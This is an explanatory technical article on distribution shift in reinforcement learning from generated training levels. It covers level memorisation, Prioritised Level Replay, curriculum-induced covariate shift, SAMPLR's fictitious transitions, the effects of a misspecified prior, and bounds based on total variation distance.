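# Distribution shift from generated training data when the target distribution is unknown

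## Why train on generated environments, and what can go wrong?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system learns from and the data it encounters in use. It is hard to avoid when the training data come from a generator, meaning any process, learned or hand-written, that produces new training examples. Designers use generators because they have too few real examples, but those examples are also all they know about the real distribution. The generator's output will therefore differ from the real distribution to some degree, and nobody can measure the difference exactly. The problem is especially clear in reinforcement learning, where a generator produces whole environments for an agent to practise in.

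### Levels and the target distribution

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that the designer has tied to success at the task. The policy, here a neural network, chooses each action based on what the agent has observed. An episode is one attempt at the task, and the return is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counted slightly less. Training adjusts the network to increase the average return.

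Most of this practice takes place in simulators. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) gives the usual reasons: real-world interaction costs more and carries safety risks. The policy then has to work in the real world from the first attempt, but an agent that has practised only in simulation may have learned more about the simulator than about the task.

A simulator can produce many versions of a task. Each version, such as a maze or race track, is called a level, and the numbers that specify it, such as the positions of the walls, are its level parameters, written $x$. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes such a family of levels as a contextual Markov decision process. All the levels share the same actions, while $x$ determines where an episode starts, how the world responds to an action, what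 the agent can observe and what earns a reward. The parameters change only between episodes, and the agent may or may not be able to observe them.

The family also comes with a probability distribution $p(x)$ over levels, called the target distribution, which describes how often each level will occur in use. For a self-driving car, $x$ would cover the city, weather, time of day and road surface, and $p(x)$ would give how often the car meets each combination. The aim of training is a policy with high expected return on levels drawn from $p(x)$.

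Designers rarely know $p(x)$. *DRED* (data-regularised environment design; Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) starts from what a designer might realistically have, which is a few hundred levels drawn from $p(x)$ and a simulator that accepts any parameters from a much larger space. The test case is a grid maze where the agent sees only a few tiles around itself. In the target family, moss tiles tend to lie near the goal and lava tiles far from it, and stepping on lava ends the episode without reward. A good policy therefore explores towards moss. The designer has 512 such mazes, but the simulator can just as easily build mazes with the tiles scattered at random, or with lava clustered around the goal, where the right policy is the opposite one. Garcin and colleagues call levels that could not come from the target distribution "out-of-context".

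### Overfitting to a few hundred levels

An agent trained only on the genuine levels, without using the rest of the simulator, can memorise those levels instead of learning the intended behaviour. Garcin and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that sees only the adjacent tiles and trains on three mazes. In each maze a trail of blue tiles leads to the goal, and the designer hopes the agent will learn to follow it. But the first observation differs between the mazes, so the agent can learn to identify the maze and head for that maze's goal location. In one maze this gives a higher return than following the blue tiles, because there is a shortcut off the trail. In a fourth maze whose first observation matches that of the maze with the shortcut, the agent will probably take the remembered route, ignore the blue tiles and miss the goal.

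Longer training on the same levels does not fix this, because the training objective rewards it. In *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020) proved that a policy which relies only on the general rules of the environment can earn less on a finite training set than one which exploits knowledge of the individual levels. They compare exploiting this knowledge to speed-running, where a player races through a video game with every hazard memorised. Their experiments used CoinRun, a platform game with a coin worth 10 points at the end of each level. Standard agents trained on 500 levels averaged 9.74 in training and 7.47 on new levels. Agents with an unlimited supply of fresh levels scored lower in training, at 9.14, but much higher on new levels, at 9.05.

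Garcin and colleagues also found direct evidence that ordinary agents encode which level they are in. They trained agents on Procgen, a suite of 16 video games with procedurally generated levels, using 200 levels of each game. They then fitted a linear classifier to predict the current level from the network's internal activity. It was right 49% of the time on average, compared with 0.5% by chance, and its accuracy ranged from 12% in the game Leaper to 92% in Miner.

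The standard measure of the damage is the generalisation gap: the average return on the training levels minus the average return on held-out levels from the target distribution. Bertran and colleagues derived an upper bound on it, which Garcin and colleagues restate as

$$\text{gap}(\pi) \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2 \, I(L;\pi)}{|L|}}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $L$ is the set of $|L|$ training levels, and $D$ is a constant such that the expected return always lies between $-D/2$ and $D/2$. $I(L;\pi)$ is the mutual information between the levels and the policy, which measures how much can be learned about the training levels from the trained policy. If this information is zero, so is the bound. If it stays constant while the number of levels quadruples, the bound halves. In practice the information may grow as levels are added, so the bound shrinks only if the information grows more slowly than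 the number of levels. Slower growth is plausible for a network of fixed size, which can store separate routes for a hundred mazes but is unlikely to have room for a hundred thousand.

Experiments are consistent with the direction of the bound. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, using the same number of training steps for each set. With 100 levels, the larger of their two main networks solved 99% of the training levels and 67% of new ones. With 16,000 levels, it solved 98% of both. For mazes, the gap between training and new levels was still 24 percentage points with 1,000 training mazes, and it closed only at around 128,000.

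The bound is less reliable for calculating actual numbers. Bertran and colleagues proved it for the average over random draws of the training set, so the gap for an unlucky set of levels can exceed it. *DRED* omits this condition when it restates the bound. Garcin and colleagues also estimate the information differently, by how well the network's activity identifies the level being played. That quantity can never exceed the logarithm of $|L|$, so for 500 CoinRun levels, with success measured from 0 to 1, the formula would cap the gap at about 0.16. Cobbe and colleagues measured a gap of 0.27 with their smaller network. Level identification is better treated as an empirical indicator, and it is a fairly good one. Garcin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.6 between it and the generalisation gap across games and sampling methods.

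The generalization gap means little without the held-out return beside it. As Kirk and colleagues point out, an agent that acts at random does equally badly everywhere, so its gap is about zero. A large gap can also be ambiguous. In one set of runs on the Procgen game Heist, *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) reports an average return of 6.94 on training levels and 3.00 on held-out ones. Random play earned 3.15 on the held-out levels, so those agents had learned nothing measurable that transferred.

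Newer networks still overfit to small sets of levels. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026), agents trained on 200 levels reached near-optimal training scores of about 0.9. For one network, sharper input images narrowed the gap between training and test scores only from roughly 0.3 to 0.23. More varied environments remain the more direct remedy. *RLVE* (2025) found the same for language models, where adding training environments improved results on held-out ones, but adding more data from the same environments was not enough.

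### Prioritised Level Replay

A designer who cannot get more levels can still change how often the agent plays each one. Designers usually sample uniformly, which gives every level the same chance. Adaptive sampling instead chooses levels by a score that changes as the agent learns. The best-known method is *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020), and many later methods build on it.

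The method keeps a buffer, which is a list of levels with a score for each and a record of when the agent last played it. The score relies on a second output that many agents learn alongside the policy, a prediction of the return still to come. After each episode the algorithm compares these predictions with an estimate of the return based on what actually happened, and averages the size of the error over all the steps. This average is the value loss, and it becomes the level's new score. The probability of replaying level $i$ is then

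$$P(i) = (1-\rho)\,\frac{(1/\text{rank}_i)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j (1/\text{rank}_j)^{1/\beta}} + \rho\,\frac{c - C_i}{\sum_j (c - C_j)}$$

where $\text{rank}_i$ is the level's place when the scores run from highest to lowest, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the top places dominate. In the staleness term on the right, $c$ counts the episodes so far and $C_i$ is the count at which the agent last played level $i$. The coefficient $\rho$ sets how much weight staleness receives. The term is there because a score describes the policy that earned it. A level with a low score might otherwise never come up again, and its score would stay frozen while the policy changed.

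The resulting distribution can be very uneven. On Procgen, Jiang and colleagues set both $\beta$ and $\rho$ to 0.1. The first term then raises $1/\text{rank}$ to the tenth power, so the second-ranked level gets less than a thousandth of the top level's weight. About nine in ten replays go to the level with the highest current score, until a new attempt changes the ranking.

Value-loss replay still raised test return by an average of 28% over uniform sampling across the 16 games, with a statistically significant gain on 10 of them. The gains appeared only when both the score and the staleness term were active. Jiang and colleagues explain the benefit as a natural curriculum. In games with sparse rewards, returns are predictable both on levels the agent has mastered and on levels far too hard for it, so a large value loss picks out levels at the edge of its ability. Garcin and colleagues attribute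 the benefit to reduced memorisation. To predict the return in a level perfectly, the network generally has to identify the level, so a very low value loss is a sign that it has begun to memorise, and the method plays such levels less often. Consistent with this, their classifier's accuracy fell from 49% under uniform sampling to 35% under value-loss replay. The two accounts are compatible, and Garcin and colleagues suspect that faster learning and better generalisation have separate causes here.

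### Covariate shift

Covariate shift is a difference between the distribution of inputs in training and the distribution in use. In this setting the inputs are levels. The criterion for success in each level stays the same, but the agent trains on levels in the wrong proportions or on levels it will never see in use. Choosing which existing levels to replay and generating new ones can each cause this shift.

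Replay shifts the distribution even when every level in the buffer is genuine. In Miner, value-loss replay scored an average of 11.3 on the training levels, against 12.6 for uniform sampling, although agents did as well as usual on the mix of levels that replay gave them. When Garcin and colleagues added more training levels, uniform sampling improved on the test set. The generalisation gap also narrowed under value-loss replay, but only because the training scores fell. They attribute this to the skewed mix of levels, and propose measuring that skew separately as the shift gap. SAMPLR, a 2022 method, can remove the shift that replay causes, but only if the designer has direct access to the target distribution.

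Generation adds levels that nobody drew from $p(x)$, and many current systems combine it with replay. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes the usual arrangement. Some of the time the algorithm samples new level parameters, scores the resulting levels and keeps the high scorers in the buffer, and otherwise it replays levels already there. But a high score shows only that the agent predicts its return badly in a level, which can easily be true of an out-of-context level. Jiang notes that even sampling the parameters at random requires arbitrary assumptions about the distribution.

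A designer with few levels therefore faces a trade-off, because an agent trained only on the genuine levels can memorise them, while one trained on a wide range of invented levels can learn behaviour that doesn't suit the task. In the moss-and-lava mazes, agents that sampled uniformly from the 512 genuine levels scored 0.93 on those levels and 0.67 on held-out ones. Garcin and colleagues also trained agents on an endless supply of mazes with randomly placed tiles, in which moss no longer pointed to the goal. These agents had no generalisation gap, but they scored only 0.38 on the same held-out levels. DRED is meant to improve on both approaches by creating new levels with a generative model fitted to the 512 genuine ones.

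## Why does exact matching need the true distribution?

An agent often has to act before it knows which level it is in. The best action depends on how likely each remaining possibility is, and those probabilities come from the target distribution. An agent trained on a different mix of levels has learned different probabilities, so it may choose a different action. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis et al., 2022) named this problem curriculum-induced covariate shift and proposed a remedy, SAMPLR (Sample-Matched PLR), which builds on Prioritised Level Replay.

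Their opening example is a self-driving car on roads that are occasionally icy, where the ice is hard to see in advance. A curriculum that picks the levels where the car has the most left to learn may pick many icy roads. The car then learns to handle ice, but it also learns to expect ice too often, so it drives slowly in fair weather.

Curricula of this kind are still widely used. In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) improved three of them by stabilising the agent's network, without changing the rules for choosing levels.

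### When a shift changes the best action

Let $\tau$ be the agent's history, meaning everything it has observed and done so far in the episode. Let $V(\pi \mid \tau, x)$ be the return that policy $\pi$ can expect from this point on in a level with parameters $x$. The agent does not know $x$, so the value of the policy given the history is an average over levels, weighted by how probable each one now is:

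$$V(\pi \mid \tau) = \sum_x p(x \mid \tau)\, V(\pi \mid \tau, x), \qquad p(x \mid \tau) = \frac{p(x)\,P(\tau \mid x)}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\,P(\tau \mid x')}$$

The formula on the right is Bayes' rule, which turns the prior $p(x)$, the probability of a level before the episode starts, into the posterior $p(x \mid \tau)$, its probability given the history. The likelihood $P(\tau \mid x)$ is the probability that level $x$ would produce this history. The agent's choices also affect how probable a history is, but they depend only on what it has seen, so their factor is the same for every level and cancels.

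The simulator determines both $P(\tau \mid x)$ and $V(\pi \mid \tau, x)$. The target distribution enters only through $p(x)$. If training draws levels from another distribution, $p_{\text{train}}(x)$, the agent learns values based on $p_{\text{train}}(x)$ instead of $p(x)$.

This happens even if nobody programs Bayes' rule into the agent, because learning averages over the training episodes that begin with the history $\tau$, and levels occur among those episodes in proportion to $p_{\text{train}}(x)P(\tau \mid x)$. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) similarly assumes that a trained sequence model predicts like a Bayesian reasoner whose prior is the distribution of its training tasks, and acknowledges that a real network only approximates this.

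Now suppose that the history rules out every level except one, $x^*$. The likelihood is zero everywhere else, so all the weight falls on $x^*$ and the sum reduces to $V(\pi \mid \tau, x^*)$. The prior has dropped out, and the shift does no harm. (The 2022 paper requires the history to have probability 1 in $x^*$. Jiang corrects this in his thesis to any probability above zero, which is all the argument needs.)

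The argument also requires shared support, meaning that the two distributions give positive probability to the same levels. A car that never trained on ice may drive badly on it even when it can detect the ice clearly. Jiang and colleagues assume shared support throughout, so their results do not cover a training distribution that leaves out part of the target.

The prior matters when the agent's history leaves some level parameters undetermined. A parameter is aleatoric if the agent cannot determine it from its history at the moment it must act. This can change over time. For example, an agent driving a car cannot tell whether a tile is icy until it drives onto it. Other parameters stay undetermined because finding them out is not worthwhile. The shift is a problem if, for some history, the highest-value policy under $p_{\text{train}}$ differs from the highest-value policy under $p$.

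Many shifts do not meet that condition. If a curriculum makes all the levels that fit the history more common by the same factor, the factor cancels in Bayes' rule. A curriculum can therefore favour large mazes, for example, as long as the mix of hidden parameters within them stays the same.

The moss-and-lava mazes do meet this condition. Until the goal comes into view, its location is aleatoric, and the same moss tile is a clue to the goal's location in the target family but not in mazes with randomly placed tiles.

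### Apple or banana

Jiang and colleagues built a game in which the effect can be calculated with simple arithmetic. The agent passes through up to eight rooms and eats either an apple or a banana in the last one. Each level has one correct fruit, which the agent cannot identify beforehand. A correct apple earns 3, a correct banana earns 10, and the wrong fruit earns nothing.

If the apple is correct with probability $a$, always choosing it earns $3a$ on average, and always choosing the banana earns $10(1-a)$. The two are equal at $a = 10/13$, or about 0.77. In the target distribution $a$ is 0.7, so always choosing the banana earns more (3.0 versus 2.1), even though the apple is correct more often.

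If the apple were correct in 30% of the curriculum's levels, or even 76%, the agent would still learn to take the banana. If it were correct in 78%, the agent would learn to take the apple, and in use it would lose 0.9 per level, almost a third of what it could have earned.

A curriculum that favors levels with high regret tends to push the agent across this threshold. Regret is the difference between the best possible return on a level and the agent's return. An agent that always takes the banana has regret only on apple levels, so the curriculum samples more of those. Once they make up more than 10/13 of the total, taking the apple gives a higher average return and the agent switches. Its regret is then on banana levels, so the curriculum starts sampling more of those instead.

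This is roughly what happened in the experiment. Each method trained for 200 million steps, in 10 separate runs. Under a robust variant of Prioritised Level Replay, the proportion of apple levels fluctuated widely, and the agent did not settle on the banana. This method had the lowest test returns of the three that Jiang and colleagues compared.

Domain randomisation, which here drew every level from the true distribution, had the right proportion of apples throughout, but its return levelled off at about 1.0. Its agents struggled with the rooms because they had to learn to kick open locked doors before they could reach any fruit, and they had no curriculum to help. The best method kept the curriculum over rooms but fixed the probability of apple at 0.7. Its agents learned to take the banana whenever they completed a level, and they solved levels with more rooms.

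The shift did less damage when the true probability of apple was 0.5 or 0.3. Jiang and colleagues explain that the curriculum then has to move the proportion further before the best choice flips. A given shift therefore matters more when the decision was close to begin with.

The game also shows why every method needs the true distribution. A second designer could have the same simulator but a target distribution in which the apple is correct 80% of the time. Every individual level would be identical for the two designers, but their best policies would be opposite. However long an agent practices in the simulator, it cannot learn which designer it is training for, so that information has to come from outside the simulator.

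Reweighting the training data also requires the true distribution. Importance sampling, the standard way to correct for a biased sample, multiplies each level's contribution by $p(x)/p_{\text{train}}(x)$. The designer knows $p_{\text{train}}(x)$, having chosen it, but can't compute this weight without the true probability $p(x)$.

### Resampling the hidden parameters

The simpler exact remedy is the one that worked in the fruit game. Jiang and colleagues call it naive grounding:

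1. The curriculum proposes a level.
2. The algorithm discards the level's aleatoric parameters, written $x'$, and keeps the rest.
3. It draws new values of $x'$ from the true distribution $p(x')$.
4. The agent trains on the resulting level as usual.

Step 3 redraws the hidden parameters from the true prior, so each value occurs in training exactly as often as it will in use. A policy that is optimal in training is therefore also optimal for the target distribution.

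Drawing from $p(x')$ alone is correct only if the hidden parameters are independent of the others, as the fruit is independent of the room layout. In the moss-and-lava mazes, the goal's location depends on where the tiles are, so the designer would have to draw it from its true distribution given those tiles. That requires knowing even more about the target distribution.

With naive grounding, the curriculum loses control over the hidden parameters. This does not matter in the fruit game, where the correct fruit affects only the final reward. It matters more on an icy road, because a skid affects the rest of the drive, and an agent that encounters ice only as often as it really occurs gets little practice at recovering from skids.

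### SAMPLR's fictitious transitions

SAMPLR lets the curriculum set the hidden parameters but corrects what the agent learns from them. For example, the agent may play a level with a lot of ice and see histories that would otherwise be rare. At each step of such a history, it learns from what would typically happen next if the level had come from the target distribution.

The objective is

$$U_{\mathcal D}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal D}\big[\,U(\pi \mid \tau)\,\big]$$

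where $\mathcal D$ is the distribution of histories that the curriculum produces and $U(\pi \mid \tau)$ is the expected return after history $\tau$ under the true posterior. The curriculum decides which situations the agent practises, and the target distribution decides what counts as a good action in each.

One training step on a replayed level goes as follows:

1. The agent has reached some state in the real level, with history $\tau$.
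2. The algorithm computes the posterior $p(x' \mid \tau)$ from the true prior $p(x')$ and draws hidden parameters from it.
3. It sets up a fictitious state consistent with both the history and the drawn parameters.
4. The agent chooses an action. A simulator applies the action to the fictitious state and returns a reward and a next state.
5. The learning update uses this fictitious reward and next state in place of the real ones.
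6. The action also goes ahead in the real level, which extends the history, and the process repeats.

Steps 2 and 3 make up the belief model, which gives the probability of each current state given the history:

$$\mathcal B(s \mid \tau) = \sum_{x'} p(s \mid \tau, x')\, p(x' \mid \tau)$$

The true prior enters through the last factor. The algorithm also computes the level's replay score from the fictitious transitions, and in the published version it draws the new levels it considers for its buffer from the true distribution.

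The method works because a policy can respond to each history separately. Choosing a better action after one history does not require choosing a worse one after another, so the optimal policy does not depend on how often each history occurs in training, as long as it occurs at all. A policy that maximises $U_{\mathcal D}$ therefore chooses the best action under the target distribution after every history in $\mathcal D$.

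Jiang and colleagues also prove a stronger result about rare levels. Let $U_x(\pi)$ be the same quantity for the histories that arise in a single level $x$. A policy $\pi$ is robustly $\epsilon$-Bayes-optimal if, for every level $x$ that the target distribution can produce and every alternative policy $\pi'$,

$$U_x(\pi) \ge U_x(\pi') - \epsilon$$

If the curriculum trains the agent on the levels where its regret is greatest, and the agent comes within $\epsilon$ of the best possible result on those levels, then its regret on every other level is also at most $\epsilon$. Training on levels sampled directly from the target distribution guarantees only that the average regret is at most $\epsilon$, so the agent could still have a large regret on a rare level.

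The theorem is about the agent's decisions, so it does not guarantee a high return on every rare level. A driver who has seen no ice yet should still drive as though ice were rare, even on a track full of it. The theorem assumes that training has reached the $\epsilon$-optimal policy, that the belief model is exact and that the curriculum finds the levels with the most regret. The algorithm cannot measure regret directly, so the experiments used a score based on prediction errors instead.

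### Driving on black ice

Jiang and colleagues tested SAMPLR in a car-racing simulator with black ice. Any tile of the track may be icy. The car cannot accelerate or brake on an icy tile, and the agent's camera image does not show the ice. They drew each track's ice rate, the probability that a tile is icy, from a Beta(1, 15) distribution, which has a mean of 1/16, or about 6%. The ice rate exceeds 0.2 on about one track in 28, and 0.4 on about one in 2,100.

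The Beta distribution makes the exact posterior easy to compute. If the car has crossed $N_+$ icy tiles and $N_-$ clear ones, the posterior for the ice rate is Beta$(1 + N_+,\, 15 + N_-)$. At each step, a second simulator copied the physical state of the first, then used this posterior to draw new ice for all the tiles ahead.

The comparison covered four methods, each with 10 runs of 5 million steps. Domain randomisation drew tracks from the true distribution with no curriculum. The other three used the robust variant of Prioritised Level Replay, either on its own, with naive grounding or with SAMPLR's fictitious transitions. The agents then drove on models of Formula 1 tracks, which were longer and more complex than any training track. A track is worth 1,000 points, divided equally among its tiles, and each time step subtracts 0.1 points. The table gives mean returns with standard errors.

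| Ice rate in the test | Domain randomisation | Replay alone | Replay with naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn from Beta(1, 15) | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | 618 ± 6 | 616 ± 6 |
| 0.2 | 332 ± 63 | 323 ± 60 | 363 ± 15 | 393 ± 13 |
| 0.4 | 95 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 75 ± 39 | 195 ± 11 |
| 0.6 | −76 ± 24 | −115 ± 12 | −79 ± 25 | −1 ± 17 |
| 0.8 | −131 ± 11 | −151 ± 6 | −139 ± 9 | −111 ± 7 |

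On the true distribution of ice, replay alone did worst, and both exact remedies beat it by more than 70 points. The two remedies performed about the same, so a designer who cares only about average return on the target distribution could use the simpler one. SAMPLR's advantage was on very icy tracks, where it was statistically significant at ice rates of 0.4 and 0.6 (p < 0.001) and 0.8 (p < 0.05). Even so, an average return of −1 at a rate of 0.6 means the car made almost no progress.

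With replay alone, the curriculum shifted the distribution in the opposite direction from the opening example, giving the agents less ice than domain randomisation did. Jiang and colleagues suggest this happened because regret grows with the size of the returns, and clear tracks offer higher returns. These agents therefore probably drove too boldly rather than too cautiously. Designers may find it hard to predict which way a curriculum will shift the distribution, and therefore hard to correct the shift by hand.

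The experiment shows that the correction works when the belief is perfect. Jiang and colleagues chose an exact posterior and a second simulator to keep errors in a learned model out of the comparison. As a result, a SAMPLR run took 42 hours, while a run of any other method took about 24.

The driving experiment is a looser test of the theory. In the theory, the policy responds to the whole history, but the network that drove the car had no recurrent memory to keep a count of icy tiles. The belief model used this count but the agent could not, so the agent could at best learn a good compromise between histories that look alike on camera.

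### Where the prior comes from

SAMPLR assumes that the designer can reset the simulator to a chosen state and knows the true distribution of the aleatoric parameters. Most simulators allow such resets or can easily be changed to allow them. Jiang and colleagues say that designers often know the distribution, either from measurements or because it is part of the task, as in games of chance.

The method originated in *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021), which trained agents for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partners' cards but not their own and give each other hints. Agents that train together tend to invent private codes that a partner from a separate training run cannot understand. For example, a hint about a card's colour may come to mean that the card is safe to play.

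Off-belief learning prevents this by having the agent interpret all past moves as if they came from a fixed policy, such as random play, so a hint carries only its literal meaning. At each turn the algorithm draws a possible hand from a belief model, plays out a fictitious turn from there and trains on the result. The agents averaged 20.92 points out of 25 when paired with copies of themselves and 20.85 when paired with agents from separate training runs.

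In SAMPLR, the curriculum takes the place of the other player. Its only move is to choose the level, and the agent learns as if that level had been drawn at random from the target distribution. The rules of Hanabi specify the 50 cards in the deck, so the probability of every deal is known exactly. Roads and buildings have no comparable rules, so a designer has to estimate the prior.

### What an error in the prior does

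In the fruit game, an error in that estimate can change the agent's action. Suppose the designer believes the apple is correct 80% of the time, when the truth is 70%. The estimated odds in favour of the apple are 4 to 1, but the true odds are 7 to 3, or 2.33 to 1. Taking the apple is right only when the odds exceed 10 to 3, or 3.33 to 1. The estimate is above this threshold and the true odds are below it, so naive grounding with the wrong figure would train the agent to take the apple and lose 0.9 per level.

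Suppose the last room also contains a note that names the correct fruit 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a note that names the apple multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The true odds become 3.5 and the estimated odds 6, both above the threshold. A note that names the banana divides the original odds by 1.5, giving 1.56 and 2.67, both below the threshold. The estimated odds are still too high by the same factor, about 1.7, but the agent now acts correctly in either case. An error in the prior odds carries over in full to the posterior odds, but it changes the action only when the true and estimated posterior odds fall on opposite sides of a threshold.

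In SAMPLR, the error would enter through the fictitious transitions. Suppose the designer measured ice only in winter and chose Beta(1, 3), with a mean of 25%, when the truth is Beta(1, 15). At the start of each episode, the second simulator would cover a quarter of the road ahead with ice. After 50 tiles, 3 of them icy, the estimated posterior mean would be 7.4% and the true one 6.1%, so most of the error would be gone. But the agent would have learned to start every drive too slowly, the kind of fault SAMPLR is meant to remove. The designer would not see this in the training returns, because the fictitious rewards come from the same wrong prior.

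Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, put a limit on such losses for Thompson sampling. This is a method for repeated choices with uncertain payoffs: at each step the agent draws one possibility from its posterior and takes the action that would be best if it were true. If an episode has $H$ steps and the average payoffs of the available actions differ by at most $B$, then using the prior $\hat p$ in place of the true $p$ changes the expected total reward by at most

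$$2H^2 \cdot \mathrm{TV}(p, \hat p) \cdot B$$

where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that the two priors give to any event. The bound makes no assumption about the form of the priors, and a version of it holds for problems in which the agent's actions change the state of the world.

For a single choice of fruit, the distance between the two priors is 0.1 and $B$ is 10, so the bound is 2, but the actual loss is much smaller. A Thompson sampler whose prior puts 80% on apples takes the apple on 80% of levels instead of 70%, and its average reward falls from 2.37 to 2.28. An agent that always takes whatever looks best loses ten times as much from the same error, because it switches fruit on every level.

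The guarantee weakens quickly as episodes get longer. With 100 steps, the bound exceeds the largest possible difference in total reward unless the priors are within half a percentage point of each other. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the dependence on $H^2$ is unavoidable for the worst priors, although it will be weaker in many problems.

Even a correct prior is not enough, because the posterior also depends on the likelihood. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses an agent that has the right prior but a slightly wrong model of how the world changes and what the agent can observe. This makes the agent's beliefs wrong too, and the model's error bounds their average error. Designers who train an agent in a simulator and deploy it in the real world face this modelling error in addition to the error in the prior.

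Jiang and colleagues consider estimating the prior from samples of the true distribution, but their experiments always used the exact prior. They warn that if a designer applies SAMPLR with a biased estimate of user demographics, the policy may also be biased towards some groups. DRED has only an estimate of the true distribution.

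## How can a generator stand in for a distribution known only from examples?

A designer who cannot write down the target distribution $p(x)$ may still have examples from it, such as the 512 moss-and-lava mazes. The designer can fit a generator to these examples and sample as many levels as training needs from the generator's distribution, $q(x)$. But $q$ can reflect only the information about $p$ in the examples and the designer's assumptions about the rest.

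### What 512 levels reveal

Suppose one kind of level makes up 1/1000 of the target distribution. A sample of 512 independent draws has about a 60% chance ($0.999^{512}$) of containing no levels of that kind. A generator fitted to such a sample has no direct evidence that they exist, so we can't expect it to produce them at the right frequency. In the other 40% of cases, the sample overstates their frequency, because even one example is 1/512 of the sample, almost twice the true share.

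If a kind of level is absent from the sample, the designer can conclude only that its probability is probably below about 0.6%, since a more common kind would have appeared at least 95% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing the 1/1000 kind at least once, the designer would need about 3,000 levels. *Lower bounds for trace reconstruction* (2018) states the general rule that distinguishing an event with probability $\delta$ from one that never happens takes a number of samples proportional to $1/\delta$.

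Common features are much easier to estimate than rare ones. In the fruit game, where the apple is correct 70% of the time, a sample of 512 levels would estimate this rate with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The agent's best choice of fruit changes only at 77%, so the estimate would almost always lead to the right choice.

Missing one rare kind of level matters little on average if it makes up only one level in a thousand. The problem is serious when rare kinds together make up much of the target distribution. If the target consisted of 1,000 equally likely kinds, 512 draws would miss about 600 of them, which would make up about 60% of the levels the agent meets in use.

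Designers can estimate this missing share without knowing $p$. The Good–Turing estimator divides the number of kinds that appear exactly once by the number of samples. In the example, about 307 kinds would appear exactly once, and 307/512 is 60%, the correct answer. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) found that the estimator closely tracked the true share on two artificial distributions. According to *NOVA* (2026), the estimator's error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the sample size, which suggests an error of a few percentage points for 512 levels. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea from situations absent from the data to those with too few examples for a system to be reliable.

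The estimator gives only a total, so the designer still does not know which kinds are missing. The estimate also depends on how the designer sorts levels into kinds. If every distinct layout counts as its own kind, all 512 mazes probably appear exactly once and the estimate is 100%, which is correct because the next maze will almost certainly have a new layout. A generator can help only by relying on an assumption about how new layouts resemble the known ones, for example that moss will still lie near the goal.

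### How much a wrong distribution can change the return

Let $V(\pi, x)$ be the average return of a fixed policy $\pi$ on level $x$, and suppose it always lies between 0 and $R$. Replacing $p$ with $q$ then changes the policy's expected return by at most $R$ times the total variation distance:

$$\Big|\sum_x p(x)V(\pi,x) - \sum_x q(x)V(\pi,x)\Big| \le R \cdot \mathrm{TV}(p,q)$$

This is because the difference in expected return is greatest when the policy earns $R$ on every level that is more probable under $p$ than under $q$, and 0 on every other level. The difference then equals $R$ times the extra probability that $p$ gives to this set of levels, and that extra probability is the total variation distance. The same argument works with $p$ and $q$ exchanged. *Lecture Note on LCSSX's Lower Bounds for Non-Adaptive Distribution-free Property Testing* (2020) gives the standard version for quantities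 between 0 and 1.

Returns in the moss-and-lava mazes lie between 0 and 1. If the distance were 0.1, a policy that averaged 0.8 on generated mazes would average between 0.7 and 0.9 on the target distribution.

Training makes things somewhat worse because it picks the policy that suits $q$. Applying the bound to both that policy and the best policy for $p$ shows that the designer can lose up to $2R \cdot \mathrm{TV}(p,q)$. For the mistaken prior in the fruit game, that limit is 2, while the actual loss is 0.9.

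Computing the distance requires $p(x)$ for every level, and sample frequencies are a poor substitute. When there are finitely many possible levels, the frequencies converge to $p$ in total variation, as *Consistent Density Estimation Under Discrete Mixture Models* (2021) notes, but a 15-by-15 grid with four types of tile has about $10^{135}$ arrangements, far more than any sample could cover. For continuous parameters such as friction, any finite list of levels stays at the maximum distance of 1 from $p$, because the list puts all its probability on values that have probability zero under $p$. Smoothing the list into a density helps, but every smoothing method converges arbitrarily slowly on some distributions. *On integral probability metrics, φ-divergences and binary classification* (2009) concludes that no method can estimate the distance consistently for all pairs of distributions.

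Estimating the distance between two distributions takes many samples even in a much simpler problem than the mazes, where the tiles depend on one another and on the goal. *Distance Estimation for High-Dimensional Discrete Distributions* (2023) considers levels with $n$ independent yes-or-no parameters, where one of the two distributions is known exactly. Any method that can reliably tell a small distance from one more than twice as large needs at least on the order of $n/\log n$ samples.

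Samples can, however, show that a generator is wrong. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) does this with a classifier that distinguishes real samples from generated ones. Suppose the classifier labels 70% of held-out real mazes and 40% of generated mazes as real. The probability that a maze is labeled real differs by 0.3 between the two distributions, so the total variation distance is at least 0.3, minus an allowance for sampling error. If the classifier finds no difference, the designer learns much less, because a better classifier might have found one.

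### Correcting the generator with weights

Since the generator's proportions will be wrong, a designer might try to correct them by importance sampling, with weights of $p(x)/q(x)$. For any quantity $f(x)$, such as a return or a training loss,

$$\sum_x p(x) f(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x)$$

so a weighted average over generated levels gives the average over the target distribution. If levels with lava near the goal are twice as common under $q$ as under $p$, each of them counts half.

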